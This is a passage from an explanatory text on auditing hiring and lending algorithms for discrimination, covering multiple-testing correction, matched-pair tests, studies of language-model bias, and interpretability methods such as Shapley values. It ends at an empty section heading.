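A model can pass on its test set and fail on the applicants for a particular job, and both verdicts can be correct. It might recommend 50% of Black players and 55% of White players in the test set, a passing ratio of 0.91. If the White applicants for a finance job happen to play more like the firm's current staff than White players in general do, the model might recommend 65% of them and 45% of the Black applicants, a failing ratio of 0.69, even though the code works as documented.

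The firm's search for a model may have added to the difference. It tried many combinations of game results and kept one that looked accurate and fair on the test set. A model chosen this way tends to look slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new people. The different cut-offs also matter, since the later study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, while the check before launch used percentiles, which clients could change.

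The later study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well the models predicted job performance, whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, or whom the employers finally hired. Their results do show that a correct check before launch can't replace measurement afterwards. Whether results are pooled or separate also matters in official audits, because New York City's rules let a vendor pool data from several employers.

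### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests 1,000 positions where no true gap exists will find about 50 "significant" results at the usual 5% level. Bommasani and colleagues addressed this with the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results.

The procedure starts from each job's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Suppose an employer tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The auditor lists them from smallest to largest and sets their limits at one-fifth of 0.05, two-fifths of 0.05 and so on, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit, here 0.025, and flags that job and every job with a smaller p-value. The job with a p-value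 of 0.045 would be significant if tested alone, but it isn't flagged here.

At pymetrics, the correction had a large effect.

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The corrected figures are right for a claim about the vendor as a whole, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they may be too strict for a regulator or applicant concerned with a single employer. A company auditing itself can use both, treating the 136 as positions to investigate and the 82 as findings to report. The written audit question should state which figures the audit will use.

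### When most people don't state their race

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race, and Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to infer it. Following EEOC guidance, they tested only positions where at least 30 people had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the test for Black applicants.

They expect their results to understate the total, because some adversely affected applicants went uncounted and some positions went untested. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but less certain for the 10.6%, which could be too high or too low if untested positions differ from tested ones, or if people who state their race score differently from those who don't. The response rate was low partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about demographics. Pymetrics had told the earlier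 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

When many employers buy screening from one vendor, the same people may fail every time. Bommasani and colleagues call this *systemic rejection*, and it doesn't have to involve any protected group. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten.

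To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated how often applicants would be rejected from every position if each position's decision were independent of the others. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so with independent decisions, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and almost nobody who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The observed rates were higher than the calculated ones for every number of applications. Part of the gap is mechanical, because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, and 42 models served more than one employer.

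The researchers then applied the same calculation to data from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the share expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that relying on one vendor links outcomes across employers.

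The contrast is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and even employers with nothing in common would repeatedly reject a weak one. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of quality to separate the two explanations. The group at the extreme is also small, with only 522 people making exactly ten applications. 4% of them is about 20 people, although 10% of those who made four is more than 3,500.

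Applying to a wider range of jobs would reduce an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, every person received at least 52 recommendations. But when they limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. An audit of one employer can't detect these repeated rejections, because the evidence is spread across all the vendor's clients.

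### Overlapping and very small groups

A system can treat men and women equally overall, and each race equally overall, while treating some combination of sex and race badly. The table of two jobs above illustrates this if job 1 is read as men and job 2 as women. In group A, the system accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, and in group B it accepts 40% of men and 60% of women. The overall rate is 50% for each sex and each group, so an auditor who checks one characteristic at a time finds nothing wrong.

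Audits that combine characteristics, such as race and sex, are called *intersectional*. Wilson and colleagues agreed to leave such combinations out because the regulations on which pymetrics based its check did not treat them as protected. The firm worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not set could itself lead to a legal dispute. Bommasani and colleagues tested these combinations and found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions that adversely affected Black women. The corresponding figures were 35.4% for Black men and 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase probably reflects the choice of benchmark, since the highest rate among eight smaller groups will usually exceed the highest among four larger ones. The researchers concluded that the pattern followed race, regardless of sex.

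Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so the bank's 2,000 applicants would average about 67 per group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that single estimates for such groups become meaningless as uncertainty grows. Some measures give small groups less weight to avoid this problem, but that lowers the standard of fairness for the people in them.

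Ferrara and colleagues calculated how small is too small. Their answer depends on how often the system refuses people in general.

| Share refused overall | Refusals needed in a group of 10 to show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

If a system refuses 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before an auditor can detect a disadvantage from the data. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten will often have groups smaller than this.

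The ordinary z-test is unreliable for groups this small, so Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method if any count in the comparison is below 30. The method starts by treating every acceptance rate as equally plausible, then updates those plausibilities with the data. If a system accepts 4 people from a group of 10, the plausible rates run from 17% to 69%. If it accepts 70% of everyone else, that rate is just outside the range, which matches the first row of the table. With more data, the method gives nearly the same answer as the z-test. The starting assumption matters most when data is scarce, so the auditors should state it.

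A company may want one figure that covers all its groups without letting the noisiest ones dominate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the *significant excess* of each gap, the part that chance can't explain. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. The bank's 15-point gap in wrong refusals, with an interval of 11 to 19, would count as 11. The small employer's 12.5-point gap would count as zero because its interval includes zero.

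The measure is useful for ranking models because it keeps a chance result in a tiny group from deciding the ranking. But it gives a score of zero both to a group that the system treats equally and to a group too small to show whether it does. A company could therefore improve its score by collecting less data. Auditors who use the measure should also list the groups that were too small to test and say what testing them would require, such as combining several years of records.

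### Reaching an answer with few queries

External auditors often pay for each test application, so they want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they run a z-test after every batch and stop when the statistic reaches 1.96, the false-positive rate rises well above 5%, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed a test for auditors who check the results after every query. The auditor first sets a tolerance for the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, such as 5 points. After each query, the method finds the pair of rates within the tolerance that best fits the answers so far, and the best-fitting pair outside it. The auditor stops and reports a violation if the data are about 16 times as likely under the pair outside the tolerance,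 or compliance if they are nearly five times as likely under the pair within it. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, up to 4,000 in total.

In tests on models that predict income, the auditor compared men with women. With a true gap of 17 points in selection rates, it needed about 200 queries on average and was right in all 20 runs. With a gap of 9 points, it needed about 2,400 queries, and at least a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. Equal opportunity was even harder to audit. With gaps of about 8 points among people who really had high incomes, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive, although using all of the roughly 3,400 available cases gave the right answer every time. Stopping early therefore works well for large violations and poorly for gaps near the limit. The stopping rules also give no exact guarantee about error rates, and the method handles only two groups.

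The auditor in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares several groups at once. It submits sets of people drawn from different groups and learns how the model's treatment of them differs, without seeing each person's result. It chooses each new set to reduce its uncertainty about those differences as much as possible. After 1,000 queries on public datasets, including German Credit divided into four groups, its estimate of the largest gap was generally much closer to the truth than estimates based on randomly chosen people.

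The method also tolerates some false answers. In one test on COMPAS data, the company could falsify answers with a probability of up to 40% to hide a gap, and the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But the tests used small research models, and the auditor already had a pool of realistic applicants whose group membership was known. A lender would also have to build a system that compares applicants, since an ordinary application form returns a decision on one person at a time.

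## Testing with matched applicants

An auditor who can see only a company's application form can still test whether the company treats groups differently. In a *matched-pair test*, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and repeats this many times to see whether applications with one name succeed more often. The auditor doesn't need access to the model or records of who would have repaid, because two people with the same file should get the same decision, whatever it is. The test shows whether the sign itself changes the decision, which is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment.

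### Field experiments on employers

The University of Chicago research brief *A Discrimination Report Card* (BFI, 2024) describes the best-known early test, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal.

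A test like that describes a labor market but not any one employer, because each advertiser receives only a few of the résumés. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, instead aimed to send 1,000 applications to each firm. Their experiment, mentioned earlier, sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They picked up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county, and sent each job up to four pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They left a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice the test.

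Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Some firms favored men and others favored women, so men and women did equally well on average. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named and graded 97 of the firms. On average, firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants at a rate 24% higher than Black applicants, compared with 3% higher at firms with the best grade.

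The researchers drew each applicant's schooling, work history and age at random, so the paired applications were not identical. One pair therefore reveals little, but the differences average out over thousands. Two identical résumés in one week might well make a recruiter suspicious. This is not a problem with software that scores each file separately, so auditors can change only the name, and each pair then provides much better evidence.

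Kline and colleagues note that it is unresolved whether organizations that send test applications to employers can sue over the results. Outside testers face more legal risk in lending, where a false statement made to influence a bank's loan decision can be a federal crime, so they should not send invented loan applications without legal advice or the bank's consent. A bank can safely run invented pairs of applications through its own model, and such a test probably also qualifies for the self-test protection in Regulation B.

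### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to an automated screen.

| | Second name accepted | Second name refused |
|---|---|---|
| First name accepted | 500 | 60 |
| First name refused | 30 | 410 |

The first name succeeds 560 times and the second 530 times, a gap of 3 percentage points. In 910 pairs both names got the same result, so these pairs give no evidence of a preference. If the name made no difference, the other 90 pairs would split about evenly, 45 each way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even:

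(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 6.63 about 1% of the time, so this result is significant at the 1% level. A slightly stricter version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3. With a tenth as many pairs, split 6 to 3, the value would be only 1.

The 95% interval for the gap between 56% and 53%, calculated from the pairs, runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and used the ordinary z-test would get a z of 1.3 and conclude that chance could explain the gap. The impact ratio of 0.95 easily passes the four-fifths rule, but that is no defense here, because an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's apparent race has engaged in disparate treatment, however small the effect on its overall rates.

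The 90 split pairs also do not show that the system discriminated in 9% of cases. Some systems, including many built on language models, give different answers when the same file is submitted again, so a system that ignored names could still split 90 pairs. Auditors measure this noise by submitting some files twice without changing them.

The noise is easy to misjudge when a test compares more than two groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in its own earlier draft. The draft divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the difference between two runs of the same file, and presented the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times as wide as the difference between two, so a system with no bias would have given nearly the same ratio. A fair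 test compares the gap between the six groups with the spread of six runs of one file.

### Language models that read résumés

Researchers can test a language model on tens of thousands of matched pairs in the time it takes to send a few hundred applications to employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

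The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points in favor of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex favored women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because companies train models to behave well. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from 2023.

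Adding realistic details to a prompt can make a model favor one group of matched applicants over another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias in simple tests where models were told not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even though every prompt still told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for these decisions, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

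Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gap between racial groups when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models that were current in mid-2026. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. To check that the test could detect bias, the researchers planted known gaps in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. For hiring, the ranking test was precise enough to rule out the penalty that an earlier study had reported, but for lending and triage it was not.

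Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. When the four files were identical except for the names, every model ranked them all equal. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on sets of files of differing quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and list position. The models described these as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

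Matching can also fail within a subset of an audit's data. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried the rating task with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. Auditors should check that each group's applications are equally strong in every subset they analyze.

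Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 a year more for men.

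However, the male and female versions also used different wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues swapped the wording on 300 résumés, describing some men as "empathetic" and some women as "decisive". The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in one of four when it described a senior expert with training in fairness. Without this second experiment, the researchers would have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's apparent sex.

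### Language models that read loan files

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested language models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The models approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

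Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighborhood instead of the name. They used 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large minority populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the applicant's actual neighborhood and once with a mostly white neighborhood of similar average income in the same metropolitan area. Only the neighborhood's relative income and minority share differed between the two versions.

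Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighborhood. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions about equally often, but when it refused both, it listed more reasons for the minority-area version. In the test with Hispanic areas of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-area version and 2.56 for the white-area version. Auditors should therefore compare everything a system returns, not just the decision.

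Instructions against bias sometimes narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. These figures probably overstate what a real lender would see, because the files gave the minority share, which a lender has no good reason to show a model. The files also lacked a credit score, so the models had little other information to use.

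Bias can also enter before the decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage paperwork, inserted deposits from invented people and companies into bank statements and asked models which deposits might have come from abroad. Seven models chose deposits with English names only 15.7% of the time, and those with non-English names far more often. A test of final approvals alone might not reveal that some applicants face extra questions about their savings.

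*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race outright and asked models to recommend an interest rate. Several of these studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so readers can see how one model's results change with the test.

| Study | Decision | Sign of group membership | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview | Name | Favored Black names by 3.0 points |
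| Tripathy and Buckmann | Mortgage approval | Name | No gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage approval, without a credit score | Neighborhood | Refused minority areas 12 points more often on average |
| *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* | Mortgage interest rate | Stated race | Racial gap as large as in human lending with a short prompt, but not with a detailed one |

A lender therefore learns very little about its own system from a result for "the model". Auditors need to test the product as the company uses it, with the same prompt, fields and model version, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

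### Testing every decision

A company that can query its own system could run the test on every real applicant. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes doing this for hiring software. The method works in four steps:

1. Someone divides the inputs into qualifications and signs of group membership.
2. The software scores the candidate as usual.
3. It scores the candidate again with the signs reset to those of the advantaged group.
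4. If the decision changes, the method flags it for a person to review.

Barach tested the idea on the Adult and COMPAS files, using simple models trained for the purpose, not a real hiring system. On Adult, 8.0% of decisions changed after the reset. Ranking decisions by the size of the change in score identified these with an accuracy of 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 for flagging everyone in a disadvantaged group. However, Barach defines a biased decision as one that the reset changes, so the test compares the method with its own output and can't show that the flagged decisions were unfair by any independent standard.

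Only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became acceptances. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of these cases, but finding 90% would require reviewing 54% of all decisions. A reviewer does not need this ranking, because the reset already shows which rejections it would reverse. Another 7.1% of decisions were acceptances that became rejections, so changing every flagged decision would mostly mean turning down people the model had accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the stated method, because moving someone to the advantaged group should rarely lower their score. The reset may instead have compared people with an average candidate, which an employer should check before using the method.

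Changing all the flagged decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio stayed well below 0.8 because education and working hours are related to sex. Barach recommends human review instead of automatic correction, which is sensible and legally safer than reversing individual results according to group. The method is probably most useful for finding patterns, such as a job where one input keeps changing the result, so that the company can fix the rule for everyone.

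### Limits of matched tests

*Names also signal class.* If a screen rejects applicants named Lakisha more often than those named Emily, it may be responding to an assumption about family income as well as race. Morla and colleagues found that the social status people and models attached to a name closely followed its apparent race, so a test with names can't fully separate the two. Auditors still have to run the test, because *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that what a model associates with a name is a poor guide to whether its decisions are biased.

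The usual remedy is to use many names for each group and check whether some do better than others. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. This suggests that employers responded mainly to race, although the test could have missed small class effects.

Auditors can also repeat the test with a different sign. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names usually produced almost no gap between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often did, sometimes in opposite directions. An auditor who gets the same result with several signs can be much more confident in it.

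*Other inputs still correlate with group membership.* A name test can't detect bias in a system that never reads names. The hiring games that Bommasani and colleagues studied contain no names or résumés, so swapping names would not have exposed the adverse impact on Black applicants. Likewise, if the bank's model ignores names, both applicants in each of the 1,000 pairs will get the same decision, however much its acceptance rates differ between groups.

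Auditors can also change other details, such as the neighborhood or college. Karvonen and Marks found gaps when they signaled race through membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, instead of through names. But each added change makes it harder to tell whether the system responded to race or to something relevant, such as the quality of the college. Changing the details separately and then together, as Keita and colleagues did with names and wording, helps to show which one affects the decision. Whatever the result, auditors should also compare real selection rates, because a matched test can't detect a neutral rule that disadvantages a group.

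*Invented files may not resemble real applicants.* Suppose the bank's system took 5 points off the score of everyone with a group B name. With a threshold of 70, the deduction would change the outcome only for people who would otherwise score from 70 to just under 75. If every test file scored 90, the auditor would find no split pairs. Auditors therefore include files near the threshold, but a test made up only of such files would overstate the share of real applicants affected.

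Starting from real applications, as Agarwal and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem. But their sample had its own bias, because they used only loans that lenders had refused and could not find a matching white neighborhood for about 53% of eligible applications from Hispanic areas of Texas. If real files are unavailable, auditors can give invented ones the same mix of incomes, debts and scores as the company's applicants, and check that the system accepts them at about its usual rate. Kline and colleagues took their 24% contact rate as a sign that employers found their applicants plausible. They tested only entry-level jobs and the first contact, so a firm that did well could still discriminate at interviews or when hiring for senior jobs.

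## Finding which inputs cause a disparity

If the bank's model doesn't use names, the gap between groups A and B must come from other inputs, such as income or length of residence. To judge whether an input belongs in the model, the auditors need to know how much of the gap it produces. They can read this directly from some models but have to run experiments on others.

### Models that people can read

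A *scorecard* awards points for a few facts about an applicant and adds them up. Analysts often build one by choosing a handful of inputs, fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights to small whole numbers. Logistic regressions with few inputs and small decision trees are also easy to read. The regression has one weight for each input, and the tree reaches its prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

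Analysts use the term *black box* for models that involve too many calculations for anyone to follow, such as random forests, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it). *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also applies the term to proprietary models, even those with simple formulas. The maker of COMPAS has described it as a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs, so it may be a black box only because it is secret.

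Rudin and colleagues stress that the method for producing a model can be as complicated as needed, provided the model itself is simple. In one of their examples, an elaborate search through possible rules produced a model that fits in a sentence. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using this model, but anyone can see that it treats young men and young women differently, and can object.

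Most authors in this field call readable models *interpretable*. The US standards agency, NIST (2021), instead defines interpretation as a person's ability to relate a model's output to the system's purpose and to their own goals. By that definition, a model is readable but not interpretable if a loan officer can follow the arithmetic but has no idea what a score of 62 implies.

### The two kinds compared on the COMPAS data

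Fleming and Bruce fit a logistic regression and a random forest to the COMPAS file, as in Fleming's talk. For each model and racial group, they compute accuracy, false positive rate, false negative rate, and AUC. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. They also report, as a percentage, the "cost of interpretability", which is the performance lost by choosing the readable model.

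ProPublica's file is public, so the comparison is easy to repeat. The models below use each defendant's age band, sex, number of earlier offenses and type of charge, but not race. The table includes a baseline rule that uses no inputs, because accuracy means little without one.

| | Predict that nobody reoffends | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.4% | 69.5% | 69.7% |
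| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| Reoffenders missed | 100% | 66% | 59% |

Interpretability lowers performance here by 0.3 points out of 69.7, or about 0.4%. Both models beat the baseline by only six points. Bruce similarly criticizes COMPAS itself as a very modest improvement on predicting that every defendant will reoffend.

The two models are almost equally accurate, but the random forest catches more reoffenders and wrongly flags more people who would not have reoffended. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* warns that two models with similar overall performance can disagree on a considerable share of cases, and describes a way to find the subgroups where they differ most. A company should therefore measure how much worse an interpretable model performs for each group and each kind of error, as well as in overall accuracy.

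A reader can work out the logistic regression's predictions by hand from its weights, but can't do this for the random forest. In the logistic regression, each earlier offense multiplies the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.18. Being a man multiplies them by 1.54, and being over 45 multiplies them by 0.22 compared with being under 25. The model therefore predicts that a man under 25 charged with a felony will reoffend if he has at least two earlier offenses. For a man over 45 on the same charge, the threshold is eleven.

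### Explaining a model afterwards

Analysts can learn about a black box by changing its inputs and observing how its predictions change. In *Fairness and Data Science*, Fleming (2021) divides these methods into global ones, which describe a model's average behavior, and local ones, which explain a single prediction. Permutation importance and partial dependence are global, and Shapley values are local.

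*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy relies on an input. The analyst measures the model's error rate on records not used to train it, then shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error rate again. The shuffle destroys the information in that column but leaves the other columns intact. On the COMPAS file, shuffling the number of earlier offenses raises the random forest's error rate from 30.0% to 41.3% and the logistic regression's from 30.3% to 39.3%. Shuffling age raises both error rates by about two points. Analysts repeat the shuffle several times and average the results, because the result of any one shuffle depends partly on chance.

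*Partial dependence* describes how the average prediction changes as one input changes. The analyst sets everyone's years at address to 1, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the model's scores, then repeats this for 2 years, 3 years and so on. Suppose the bank's average score is 64 with one year, 71 with five and 72 with twenty. Staying five years instead of one then raises the average score by 7 points, but staying twenty instead of five adds only 1. An average can hide opposite effects, as when a longer stay raises the scores of tenants and lowers those of homeowners. To check for this, analysts can draw a separate line for each person in an individual conditional expectation plot.

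*Shapley values* divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant scores 70, and one applicant scores 50 because of a low income and a recent move. Giving the average applicant this person's income lowers the score by 8 points, to 62, and then adding the recent move lowers it by 12, to 50. If the move is added first, it lowers the score by 4 points, to 66, and income then lowers it by 16, to 50. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 12 points for income and 8 for the move. Together these add up to the 20-point difference. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut.

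| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy would the model lose without the information in this input? |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score change as this input rises or falls? |
| Shapley values | How much did each input move this person's score away from the average? |

An input can matter greatly to a model's accuracy but contribute nothing to the gap between groups if its average value is the same in both. To explain a disparity, auditors have to account for group membership when they measure each input's effect.

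### Dividing a gap among the inputs

The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the bank's model starts with a raw score of this kind, and the analysts have put all the inputs on a common scale. Each input then contributes its weight multiplied by the gap between the groups' averages for that input, and these contributions add up to the gap between the groups' average raw scores.

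| Input | Weight | Average gap, A minus B | Contribution | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Years at address | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Repayment record | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 13% |
| Total | | | 0.46 | 100% |

Years at address has the smallest weight but accounts for 43% of the gap, as much as income, because the groups differ most on it. Ranking the inputs by weight alone would have put it last. Contributions can also be negative. If group B had the better repayment records, that input would narrow the gap, and the shares of the other two inputs would add up to more than 100%. Reporting the contributions is then clearer than reporting the shares.

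For a black-box model, auditors can calculate everyone's Shapley values, average them within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's. These differences add up to the gap in average scores. For a linear score, they equal the contributions in the table if the calculation fills in the other inputs from the general pool of applicants.

An input may contribute a fixed amount to the gap in average scores, but its contribution to the gap in loan acceptance rates depends on which other contributions have already been cancelled. Suppose the raw scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, with 80% of group A and 50% of group B above the threshold. Adding 0.20 to every group B score would cancel the contribution of years at address and raise that group's acceptance rate to about 64%. If the auditors had already cancelled the other two contributions, the same 0.20 would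 raise the rate from 68% to 80%. Years at address therefore accounts for 14 of the 30 points if it is cancelled first and 12 if it is cancelled last. Shapley values average over all the orders, which gives about 13.

The auditors also have to choose which applicants' averages to compare. The bank is mainly concerned with wrong refusals, which affect only people who would repay. In the five-score version of the loan example, the groups' average scores differ by 20 points among all applicants but by only 8 among those who would repay. Some of the 20-point gap reflects real differences in repayment. To explain the wrong refusals, the auditors should divide the 8-point gap among the inputs, using data only from applicants who would repay.

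### Whether the input earns its place

After finding an input that widens the gap, the auditors measure how much it adds to accuracy. Suppose the bank makes 82% of its decisions correctly. Shuffling repayment records lowers accuracy to 70%, shuffling income lowers it to 76%, and shuffling years at address lowers it to 81%. Income and years at address widen the gap equally, but income adds six points of accuracy and years at address adds only one.

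The bank then has to give a business reason for using years at address. It might say that settled people are easier to trace if they stop paying. To test this, the auditors can check whether, among applicants with similar incomes and repayment records, those who moved recently default more often in both groups. They also have reason to suspect this input because the bank's datasheet lists length of residence among the inputs that help predict group membership. An input that widens the gap, adds little accuracy and has a weak justification is the best place to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The bank would have to test any alternative by replacing the input and refitting the model.

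Income widens the gap just as much, but it is a harder case because a lender has an obvious reason to ask whether people can afford their repayments. The auditors could still check whether the bank measures income badly for one group, for example by ignoring irregular wages.

An outside auditor who has a company's scores but not its model can compare those scores with actual outcomes. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fits two readable models to the same people and the same inputs. One predicts the company's risk score, and the other predicts the actual outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Differences between the two models suggest where the score departs from the outcomes. If the first model deducts 10 points for a recent move and the second deducts only 4, the company's score probably penalizes movers too heavily. However, the second model can be wrong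 about people the lender refused, because of selective labels.

Tan and colleagues tried the method on four datasets, including COMPAS and loans from the online lender Lending Club. They also devised a test for missing inputs and found that ProPublica's file probably lacks at least one important input to the COMPAS score, so any account of COMPAS that relies on this file is likely to be incomplete. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler (2023) warns more generally that a readable copy of a model is not the same model as the original.

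A wrong assumption about the original model can also distort the copy. Rudin and colleagues found that the COMPAS guide for practitioners gives an equation in which risk falls steadily with age, but the relationship appears curved in the Florida data. They say that errors like this can mislead later analyses, including ProPublica's. For example, if the score is especially high for very young people and one racial group is younger, an analyst who assumes a straight line may attribute the leftover difference to race.

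### How explanations mislead

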